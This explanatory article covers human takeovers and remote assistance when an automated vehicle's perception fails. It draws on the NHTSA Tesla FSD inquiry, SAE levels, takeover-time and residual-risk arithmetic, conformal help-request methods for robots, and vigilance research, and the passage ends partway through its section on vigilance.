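# Takeover requests and remote assistance when an automated vehicle's perception fails

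## How a person comes to be the backup for machine perception

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fog, dust, glare or an unfamiliar scene can occasionally leave the software unable to tell what lies ahead, and designers often rely on a person to step in. That person may be a car owner behind the wheel, a paid test driver, or a remote operator in a control room. A takeover request, which United Nations rules call a transition demand, is a signal for a person to resume driving. Remote assistance is advice or information sent by a person elsewhere while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

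A car is travelling on a motorway late on a winter afternoon, steering, braking and accelerating by itself with cameras as its only sensors. The road turns west, and low sun turns most of the forward camera's image white. A few hundred metres ahead, traffic has stopped. Whether the car stops too depends on a sequence of five steps: perception degrades, the system detects the degradation, it issues a request or a warning, a person responds, and the response determines whether the car slows in time.

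The example is invented, but it closely resembles real cases. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that drivers must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that the agency had yet to analyse. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash.

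### Where the chain breaks

Time lost at an early step cannot be recovered at a later one. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to time the steps separately: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged or hand over, how long before any alert, and how long between the alert and disengagement.

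Suppose the software continuously scores how badly glare is degrading the image and warns the driver when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings, and perhaps needless sudden braking, but the software then misses more real degradation. NHTSA wants to know what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms in poor visibility, and whether missed detections rose as a result.

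Tesla began work on an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla has also tried to prevent the degradation itself. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare (cited in NHTSA 2026, the closing summary of the agency's earlier inquiry). If that is correct, the car would not need a human backup for low sun, but it still would for fog and dust.

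Drivers can also miss a warning that the system does give. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver squinting into the sun could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the changes and what testing it did on drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene.

The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system could not handle the conditions, or did not know that they were responsible for stepping in. Its letter quotes public statements that could confuse drivers about that responsibility. When a user asked on X about texting while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

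None of this is a finding of defect. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer all or part of eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those on driver alerts and false alarms. The nine crashes also can't be used to judge how often drivers take over successfully, because a driver who lowers the visor and brakes in time leaves no crash report. The count may also be low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes.

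### Who watches, who may look away, who must act

A person's duties depend on the vehicle's level of automation. The usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from J3016, a document published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new one-line descriptors, which SAE offers as an aid to understanding and not as definitions. Under these descriptors, Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision". At Level 3 a human must drive only after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4 the system works under defined conditions and needs no human driving to mitigate risk, and at Level 5 it does so in all conditions in which humans can drive.

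Five human roles matter here, and they do not map neatly onto the levels.

| Role | SAE level | Who watches the road | May the person look away? | Who must act when perception fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | 2 | The person, throughout | No | The person, with or without a warning |
| Fallback-ready user | 3 | The system | Yes, while able to respond | The person, after a request or an evident malfunction |
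| Safety driver | Usually 4, under test | The person, as a check on the system | No | The person, with or without a warning |
| Remote assistant | 4 or 5 | The system | Yes, between calls | The system, with the assistant's advice |
| Remote driver | Usually takes over from 4 or 5 | The person, through a video link | No, while driving | The person |

The supervising driver's role is the simplest, but also the easiest to forget. The online gloss *Driving Automation Definitions* states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." If the low-sun car is Level 2, its driver has this role, however well the car has performed for the previous thousand kilometres.

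At Level 3, the user may read or watch a film but still has duties. *Level of Driving Automation*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reproduces these duties. The user must be receptive to requests to intervene and to relevant failures in the vehicle's own systems, and must take over in a timely manner in either case. The user also decides whether and how to bring the car to a safe state.

A safety driver is a company employee who supervises a test or early-service vehicle from inside it. SAE assigns levels by what designers intend a feature to do, so a prototype robotaxi can count as Level 4 even while the employee inside has to monitor it as a Level 2 driver would. As the prototype improves, the employee has fewer errors to catch.

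Writers use the terms for remote roles loosely, and Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) try to sort them out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. A remote assistant might identify an object, interpret another road user's hand gesture or approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed, but the vehicle still steers and brakes. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, usually for a short stretch before handing back control. Some researchers add "remote intervention" for cases in between, such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a stationary vehicle to continue.

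SAE defines all these roles by what the design expects of a person, not by what the person does. For example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver". A court or regulator can therefore use a car's level to determine who should have been watching, but needs evidence to determine whether anyone was, or could have kept it up for hours.

### Announced and silent failures

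An announced failure is one that the system detects and signals to a person. A silent failure is one that the system fails to detect or signal, so a person must notice it unaided. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe any visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise, which is close to asking for a list of silent failures.

Announced and silent failures require quite different things of a person. After an alert, the person knows something is wrong and has to look up, understand the scene and act. Without an alert, the driver has to keep watching for a rare failure, possibly for months, while the car may hold its lane perfectly. Quick reactions are of little use to a driver who doesn't know there is anything to react to, so good results with announced failures are no reason to expect good results with silent ones.

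Supervising drivers and safety drivers are responsible for both announced and silent failures. The fallback-ready user is responsible for announced failures and for breakdowns that anyone in the car would feel, such as a burst tyre. A person watching a film won't notice a washed-out camera image, so a Level 3 car has in effect no human backup against a silent failure of perception, and its maker has to make sure the car detects such failures. Remote assistants are in much the same position. SAE's definition, which Shi and colleagues quote, makes their help "event-driven", meaning that it begins when the vehicle meets a situation it can't manage. If the system doesn't detect the problem, a remote assistant won't know to help unless they happen to be monitoring that vehicle's video at that moment.

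Real crashes do not always fit clearly into either the announced or the unannounced category. An alert half a second before impact is formally an announcement, but it comes too late for the driver to act.

### The clock after a takeover request

Researchers who study Level 3 driving describe a takeover with three quantities. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point when the automation can no longer cope. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate steering or braking input. The takeover buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre, equal to the time budget minus the takeover time.

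*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that studies commonly record the driver's "first deliberate input" when the steering wheel has turned by more than about two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Other researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. A driver can grab the wheel by reflex before understanding the situation, so the earlier measure can make the driver seem ready sooner than they are.

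Suppose the low-sun car has Level 3 automation and is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. It can hold its lane but cannot deal with the stopped queue, which is 240 metres ahead when it issues the takeover request. At constant speed it would reach the queue in 8 seconds, which is the time budget. Suppose also that the driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, close to the average across the studies that Liang and colleagues cite, and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared.

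| Seconds after the request | Distance to the queue | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 m | The system issues the takeover request |
| 2.7 | 159 m | The driver starts to brake; the takeover time ends and a buffer of 5.3 s remains |
| 7.7 | 84 m | The car comes to rest |
| 8.0 | 84 m | The time budget ends; without braking, the car would have hit the queue |

Braking from 30 metres per second at that rate takes 5 seconds and 75 metres, so this driver stops short of the queue. A driver who needs 6 seconds to take over starts braking 60 metres, or 2 seconds, from the queue and hits it at about 48 km/h. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so some drivers will be this slow, and a time budget that is long enough for the average driver can be too short for them.

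Late detection has the same effect even when the driver responds normally. If the takeover time is again 2.7 seconds but the system recognises the glare 3 seconds later than before, the budget falls to 5 seconds. The driver begins braking 69 metres from the queue, and the car strikes it at roughly 31 km/h. An investigator who examined only the driver's reaction would find no fault.

When a system fails silently, it makes no takeover request, so there is no takeover time in the strict sense. Researchers instead have to measure how long people take to notice the failure and how many never notice it.

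### When nobody takes over

When an automated vehicle cannot continue and nobody takes over, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped or otherwise stable state. Who is responsible for reaching that state depends on the level of automation. In the previous edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 3 car whose user ignores the takeover request may use a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even after a complete power failure. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous.

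Stopping removes the vehicle's own energy from a crash it might cause, but gives less protection against crashes that others might cause. On a motorway with low sun, the drivers coming up behind face the same glare. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that relying on a stop for safety assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and they collect cases in which it could not. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in travel lanes on narrow streets and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until first responders moved the robotaxi by hand.

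These cases come from news reports, public hearings and city records. They establish that a cautious stop can do harm, but not how often, because harmless stops go unreported. They also show why operators of driverless fleets keep people on call to get stopped vehicles moving again. A system that has not detected a failure in its own perception will trigger neither a stop nor a takeover request.

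Evidence about one role transfers poorly to another because the roles differ so much. Simulator experiments on takeover requests apply mainly to the fallback-ready user, whose task begins with a signal. Laboratory studies of people watching for rare targets over long periods, and experiments in which the automation fails without warning, are more relevant to supervising drivers and safety drivers. Surveys can show whether car owners know which role they have, and crash investigations can show what particular drivers were doing when the system failed. Remote assistants and remote drivers need separate experiments. Staffing figures and incident reports from working fleets also matter for these roles, because a skilled operator who is busy with another vehicle cannot answer a call. Probability models apply to every role, but they are most relevant to people who must catch silent failures that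 almost never happen.

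## What probability says about a human backup for rare failures

### How much risk gets past the person

Residual risk is the rate of failures that neither the system nor the person deals with. A short formula splits it by source:

Residual risk = failure rate × [share announced × chance the person then fails + share silent × chance the person misses it]

In an illustrative example not based on a real vehicle, the system announces 90% of its perception failures. The person fails to handle 2% of the announced failures and 33% of the unannounced ones. The 33% figure is at least plausible, since roughly a third of drivers crashed in one experiment with unannounced failures. Announced failures that the person doesn't handle make up 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%, of all failures, and unannounced ones make up 0.1 × 0.33, or 3.3%. The person therefore fails to handle 5.1% of all failures, and about 65% of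 those are unannounced. If perception fails once per 10,000 hours, the person fails to handle one failure about every 196,000 hours.

Changing one input at a time shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Failures that get through, per 100 original failures | Fall in residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | – |
| Person fails after 1% of requests, not 2% | 4.2 | 18% |
| Person never fails after a request | 3.3 | 35% |
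| Person misses 16.5% of silent failures, not 33% | 3.45 | 32% |
| System announces 95% of failures, not 90% | 3.55 | 30% |
| System announces 99% of failures | 2.3 | 55% |
| Perception fails half as often | 2.55 | 50% |

Even a driver who responded perfectly to every request would remove only about a third of the risk. Getting the system to announce half of its silent failures would remove nearly as much. Halving the number of silent failures the driver misses would remove slightly more, but there is no obvious way to make people that much better at noticing something that almost never happens.

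The ranking depends on the inputs. With the same human figures, once the system announces more than about 94% of failures, announced failures become the larger source of risk and the response to a request matters more. The formula also gives every failure equal weight, whether the system misses a traffic cone or a lorry. It treats its inputs as independent, although in practice changing one tends to change the others.

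### Most requests are false

As with the glare warning, a more sensitive detector catches more failures but also issues more false requests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a particular request is real is the number of real requests divided by the number of all requests. Suppose again that perception fails once per 10,000 hours and the system detects 90% of failures. If it also issues one false request per 100 hours, then over 10,000 hours the driver gets 0.9 real requests and 100 false ones, so only about 1 request in 112 is real.

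Even with this fairly good detector, the driver would have little reason to believe that a given request was real. Someone who uses the system for 300 hours a year would get three false requests a year and a real one about every 37 years.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same argument about collision alarms. Engineers had built sensitive alarms with few false activations, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would be followed by one. If better perception makes failures ten times rarer and false takeover requests stay as common, the proportion of requests that are real falls to about 1 in 1,100. For half of the requests to be real in the original example, false ones would have to fall to about one per 11,000 hours.

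These figures cover only requests about failed perception. A Level 3 car may also request a takeover because the motorway is ending. Such a request is genuine and gives the driver some practice.

A low threshold for making requests seems right, because a missed failure can kill someone and a false request is only a few seconds' annoyance. In the illustrative model, announcing a failure cuts the chance that the person fails from 33% to 2%, a drop of 31 percentage points. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless request, a request is worth making whenever the chance of a real failure exceeds 1 in 3,100. By that standard, a system that makes 111 false requests for every real one isn't badly tuned.

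The calculation assumes that drivers' failure rate after a real request stays at 2%. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 99% but also produces ten times as many false requests. If drivers respond as before, residual risk falls from 5.1% of failures to 2.3%. If they start to take requests less seriously and their failure rate after a real one rises to 4.8%, the gain disappears. How drivers react to false requests therefore needs to be measured. For a remote operator, a false request also takes up time that another vehicle may need.

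*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) was an early attempt to plot this trade-off for driving software. It used a model trained to predict when a driving system would fail, handed the riskiest scenes to a human, and plotted the reduction in failures against the share of time the human had to drive. The trained model did better than alerts at regular intervals or alerts based on the driving network's own uncertainty. A designer could use such a curve to see how much human driving it takes to avoid each failure, but would still need separate evidence on how well people cope when they are handed a scene.

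### Calibrated rules for asking for help

Robotics researchers can set the threshold from data, with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known example is KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots that plan with a large language model. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

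The language model reads a text description of the scene and proposes several next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model then gives each option a probability. Language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives a cut-off from past cases with known answers. The researchers label the correct option in N calibration scenes and score each scene as 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a tolerated error rate of ε, the cut-off q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 scenes and a tolerated error rate of 15%, q is the 85th score.

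In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If only one is left, it acts; otherwise it asks a person to choose. In its basic form, the method guarantees that the correct option is kept at least 85% of the time, however poor the language model is, though the robot asks for help more often with a poor model. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

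In a sorting task with a real robot arm and a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of trials, which is tolerable for a tabletop task.

Ren and colleagues list several assumptions behind the guarantee. New scenes must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. The robot's perception must be accurate enough for the text to describe the objects correctly. The robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses, and the person must answer faithfully. In their kitchen experiment, where one of these assumptions failed, 87% of plans were correct, against a target of 85%, but the robot completed only about 76% of the tasks.

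A car blinded by low sun would violate the assumption about perception. Rarity is also a problem, because the basic rule needs at least 9,999 labelled calibration scenes to be useful at an error rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer, the cut-off keeps every option and the robot always asks for help.

Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the technique to changing conditions and occasional human feedback. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it picks. Their robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and includes "none of the above" among the options. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene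 for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. The guarantee still depends on accurate predictions of each movement's outcome.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) shows most clearly how much a change of surroundings matters. The researchers calibrated a conformal trigger to miss no more than 20% of the steps at which a robot arm needed help. On familiar scenes it caught 82% of those steps, but only 32% of its requests were justified. After the researchers moved objects around and added new ones, it missed 25%, and nothing in the method signalled that the limit no longer held. A small neural network trained on step-by-step labels caught 78% of the steps on familiar scenes, and 80% of its requests were justified, but it caught only 43% on the changed scenes.

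Judging from the reported accuracy, the arm needed help at about a quarter of all steps. If a vehicle's perception failed only once in 10,000 hours, nearly all the alarms from a trigger with the same error rates would be false.

A designer can instead calibrate on data from normal operation, which is plentiful. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot, flagging any run that looks more unusual than nearly all the normal ones. This guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds once sensors drift or the environment changes. None of these methods, then, can guarantee that the silent share in the residual-risk formula is small.

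### Bainbridge's argument

Whatever the detector misses is left to the person, and Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that better automation makes that person worse at the job. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are mostly rare and difficult.

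Meanwhile the operator gets out of practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. Bainbridge points out that something is usually wrong when the operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. The operators of the early 1980s had learned by running plants manually, and the next generation would not have that experience. The same could happen with drivers who have rarely driven without automation.

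An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, while a driver who has been reading has only a few seconds to do the same.

Bainbridge argued that people can't keep watching for events that hardly ever happen, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as a lane-keeping system would if it coped with worsening visibility until the last moment. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response has to be automatic. If that can't be done and the consequences of failure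 are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Much of this is reasoning from experience, but researchers have since tested parts of it, including the prediction that with more automation, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies found this pattern, but very few of the studies used professionals in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no support for it among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator.

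Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the failure of a valve in the plant, while the automated assistant helping the operators kept working. ("DOA" is degree of automation.) They also thought that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for cars, where the automation that the driver relies on is what fails. But even Wickens and colleagues, some of whom wrote the original meta-analysis, concluded that the question remains open for real workplaces.

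A more recent experiment fits the lumberjack pattern. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. The automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for half of the students, and only highlighted pairs that might conflict for the other half. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning. The students with more automation took longer to resolve the missed conflicts. But the students were novices, and automation that fails one time in five gives people far more reason to stay alert than a car that fails once in 10,000 hours.

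Even if Bainbridge is right about the person, total risk can still fall, because it also depends on how often the person is needed. Suppose engineers cut the failure rate from 100 to 10 per million hours, but drivers become so inattentive that they miss 66% of silent failures instead of 33%. The share of all failures that get past drivers rises to 8.4%, but the number falls from 5.1 to 0.84 per million hours. Once failures are about 20 times rarer than at the start, fewer get through than originally did, even if the person catches nothing.

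A smaller improvement in the system can increase the total. Suppose the failure rate only halves, while the share of failures that drivers miss when the system gives no warning rises to 80% and the share they fail to handle after a request rises to 5%. The total then rises to 6.25 per million hours. This can happen while a system is reliable enough to make its driver less attentive but still needs the driver fairly often. The calculation doesn't show how quickly real drivers get worse.

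### When glare affects both the camera and the driver

People who estimate the safety of a backup often multiply the machine's average failure rate by the person's. That works only if the failures are independent, but low sun and fog can impair a camera and a person's eyes at the same time. In the illustrative figures below, 2% of encounters with a hazard happen in glare or fog, and the two failures are independent within each column.

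| | Clear view | Glare or fog | Average over all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| System misses the hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Watching driver misses it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | about 1.4 in 100 |
| Both miss it | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 | about 41 in a million |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 4 in a million, which is too low by a factor of ten because nearly all the cases where both the system and the human miss happen in the 2% of encounters with poor visibility. The residual-risk formula avoids this error only if its 33% is the human's chance of a miss in the conditions where the system fails silently, so a figure from a simulator set to clear weather is unsuitable.

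Engineers know the problem of shared failures well from machines that back up other machines. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) makes it a design principle that the main driving channel and its supervisor should not share a cause of failure, which is hard to achieve. Direct statistical proof that an automated car is safer than a human needs an impractical amount of labelled data, so developers are tempted to prove the parts separately and combine the results. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether neural networks doing the same vision task make independent errors. In at least some cases the errors were not independent, even when the networks had separate training data, different designs and a training method meant to make them err independently.

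A model's result can also depend heavily on its assumptions about joint failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models the software that chooses the car's actions as failing more often when perception has already failed. Double failures are still unlikely in this model, but the paper limits that result to its chosen parameters.

There is much less evidence on humans and machines failing together. The nine Tesla crashes on NHTSA's list are only suggestive. Conditions that impair the car's perception can also impair the driver's view, but estimating the correlation would also require data on cases that ended without a crash.

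Human and software failures can also be negatively correlated. Software may fail to make sense of a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through, but a person who is looking will usually understand either at once. For such failures, multiplying the average failure rates makes the human backup look worse than it is. Even when glare dazzles a driver who is watching, the driver knows it and can slow down, unlike software that hasn't detected the problem.

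## Laboratory studies of long watching and rare targets

To estimate how many silent failures drivers will miss, engineers need to know how often people miss rare events. Psychologists began to measure this because British airmen in wartime were missing the radar blips of German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The airmen were well trained and motivated, but the National Academies' *Workload Transition* recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

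### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a dial like a clock face. A pointer moved around it in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. In results published in 1948, observers caught fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists now call this the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection or a slowing of response as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. Even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive in tests that lasted more than two hours, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

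*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of this research. It reproduces early curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour, and in all three performance declined over time. Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, and caffeine counteracts it in both animals. Dolphins, which can sleep with half the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours.

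### Telling fatigue from expectation

A person who catches fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may see just as well but, after so long without a signal, need stronger evidence to report one. *Beyond detection rate* points out that detection rates alone obscure this difference. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by using false alarms as well.

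In signal detection theory, each look at the road produces some amount of evidence of danger. The amounts from ordinary scenes form a bell curve, and those from scenes with a hazard form a second bell curve higher up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The observer responds whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, called the response criterion. A common measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when the cut-off is above the midpoint, which means the observer leans towards answering "nothing there".

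Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of hazards detected) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of ordinary scenes taken for hazards). The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In this invented example, a driver starts out fresh and then deteriorates in one of three ways.

| Driver | Hazards detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
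|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Tired | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Expects nothing | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fresh, but daydreaming 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

All three deteriorated drivers miss 31% of hazards. The tired driver also has more false alarms than before, because ordinary scenes have become harder to tell from dangerous ones. The driver who expects no hazards has almost no false alarms. The daydreamer is a problem for the theory because the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the driver was paying attention.

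Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less able to tell targets from non-targets or more cautious about reporting them. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion for reporting, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in modern experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly go down. If hits fall and false alarms can't, calculated sensitivity drops even when the observer has only become more cautious.

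Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. They also describe a reanalysis of a large data set in which evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared once the method allowed for moments when people weren't responding at all. The shift towards caution has been found more consistently than the loss of sensitivity.

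### Misses when hazards are rare

People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those at airport baggage checks. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. According to Cox's (2026) summary of earlier work in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people typically also make fewer false alarms when targets are rare, and give up searching sooner when no target is present.

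*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested the effect with real dashboard-camera footage. Licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that would need an immediate response, such as a pedestrian, an animal or a braking car. The clips ended just before the filming driver reacted, so that sudden braking or swerving would not reveal the answer. Each participant did one session in which hazards were common and one in which they were rare, on different days. The first four experiments had 16 participants each and the last had 32.

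| Experiment | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18.2% (hazards in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (4%) |
| No feedback on individual clips | 23.6% (50%) | 26.6% (4%) |
| Feedback only after a miss | 16.1% (50%) | 25.6% (4%) |
| Participants could correct their answers | 18.0% (50%) | 34.1% (4%) |
| Rarer hazards, with feedback | 36.6% (10%) | 56.9% (1%) |

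In the first experiment, sensitivity hardly differed between the sessions (2.31 with common hazards and 2.53 with rare ones), but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. When hazards were rare, participants could see them about as well but were more reluctant to report them.

This was sensible if the aim was to give as few wrong answers as possible. At the error rates from the common-hazard session, participants would have given about 45 wrong answers over 500 clips with 20 hazards, nearly all of them false alarms. They actually gave about 15. The feedback was only "correct" or "incorrect", so a missed pedestrian counted the same as an unnecessary alarm.

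Drivers face very unequal costs. If p is the share of scenes with a hazard, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] / d′

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, hazards appear in 4% of scenes and sensitivity is 2.5, the best criterion is about 1.3, which is stricter than the one the participants chose. If a hazard appears in one scene in 10,000 and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rarity and the severity cancel out, and the driver shouldn't favour either response. An online test in which nobody can get hurt doesn't measure how far real danger would move people back towards that neutral point.

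In the last experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, half the participants read that people often miss rare events and that it was important to look for them. This made no significant difference. The 57% miss rate in that experiment is fairly imprecise because each person saw only five hazards in the rare session, so one miss moved a participant's score by 20 percentage points.

People can be more likely to miss even very dangerous hazards when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data using danger ratings from 48 other drivers. With feedback after every clip, participants missed the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. When participants could correct their answers, the increase for that quarter was about 6 percentage points, too small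 to distinguish clearly from zero in a study of this size.

The corrections matter because Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had challenged the whole effect in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Their participants searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool. When tools appeared in 2% of pictures, people missed 31% of them, but a group who could change their previous answer missed only 10%. On the road clips, the option to correct an answer removed much less of the effect. Song and Wolfe also note that a driver may have no time to correct a slip.

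Feedback is a harder problem in applying these results to cars. When participants got no feedback on individual clips, rarity made little difference. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves feedback, for instance by noticing that they braked for nothing, and that this could make them slower to act next time. That seems likely for someone supervising an automated car, who will repeatedly find that the car was handling the situation. The driver also learns nothing from missing a failure that happens to end harmlessly.

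### Forty minutes in an automated car

The clips lasted a fraction of a second, but a supervising driver has to keep watching. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed during the drive. Participants also found the job demanding and stressful, although carmakers don't usually describe it that way.

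Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a second experiment by the same team. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, took part for course credit. The simulated car drove itself at 97 km/h along a straight rural road in fog. Every two or four seconds it passed a vehicle waiting at a junction, and each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The automation could not detect the vehicles that stuck out, so participants had to respond to them by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

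Detection was highest in the first ten minutes, fell in the second ten and then roughly levelled off. Between the first and last ten minutes, it dropped by 20% in the hardest version of the task and 6% in the easiest. Unlike the inattentive Uber test driver in the fatal crash of 2018, the participants had handed in their phones and watches and had nothing to do but look at the road, so misuse of the system can't explain their misses.

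The experiment also tested two competing explanations of the vigilance decrement. In the resource account, watching is hard work that drains a limited mental supply faster than it refills. In the underload account, the watcher has too little to do, gets bored and thinks about something else. The accounts suggest opposite remedies, since extra work should harm a drained driver but might help a bored one.

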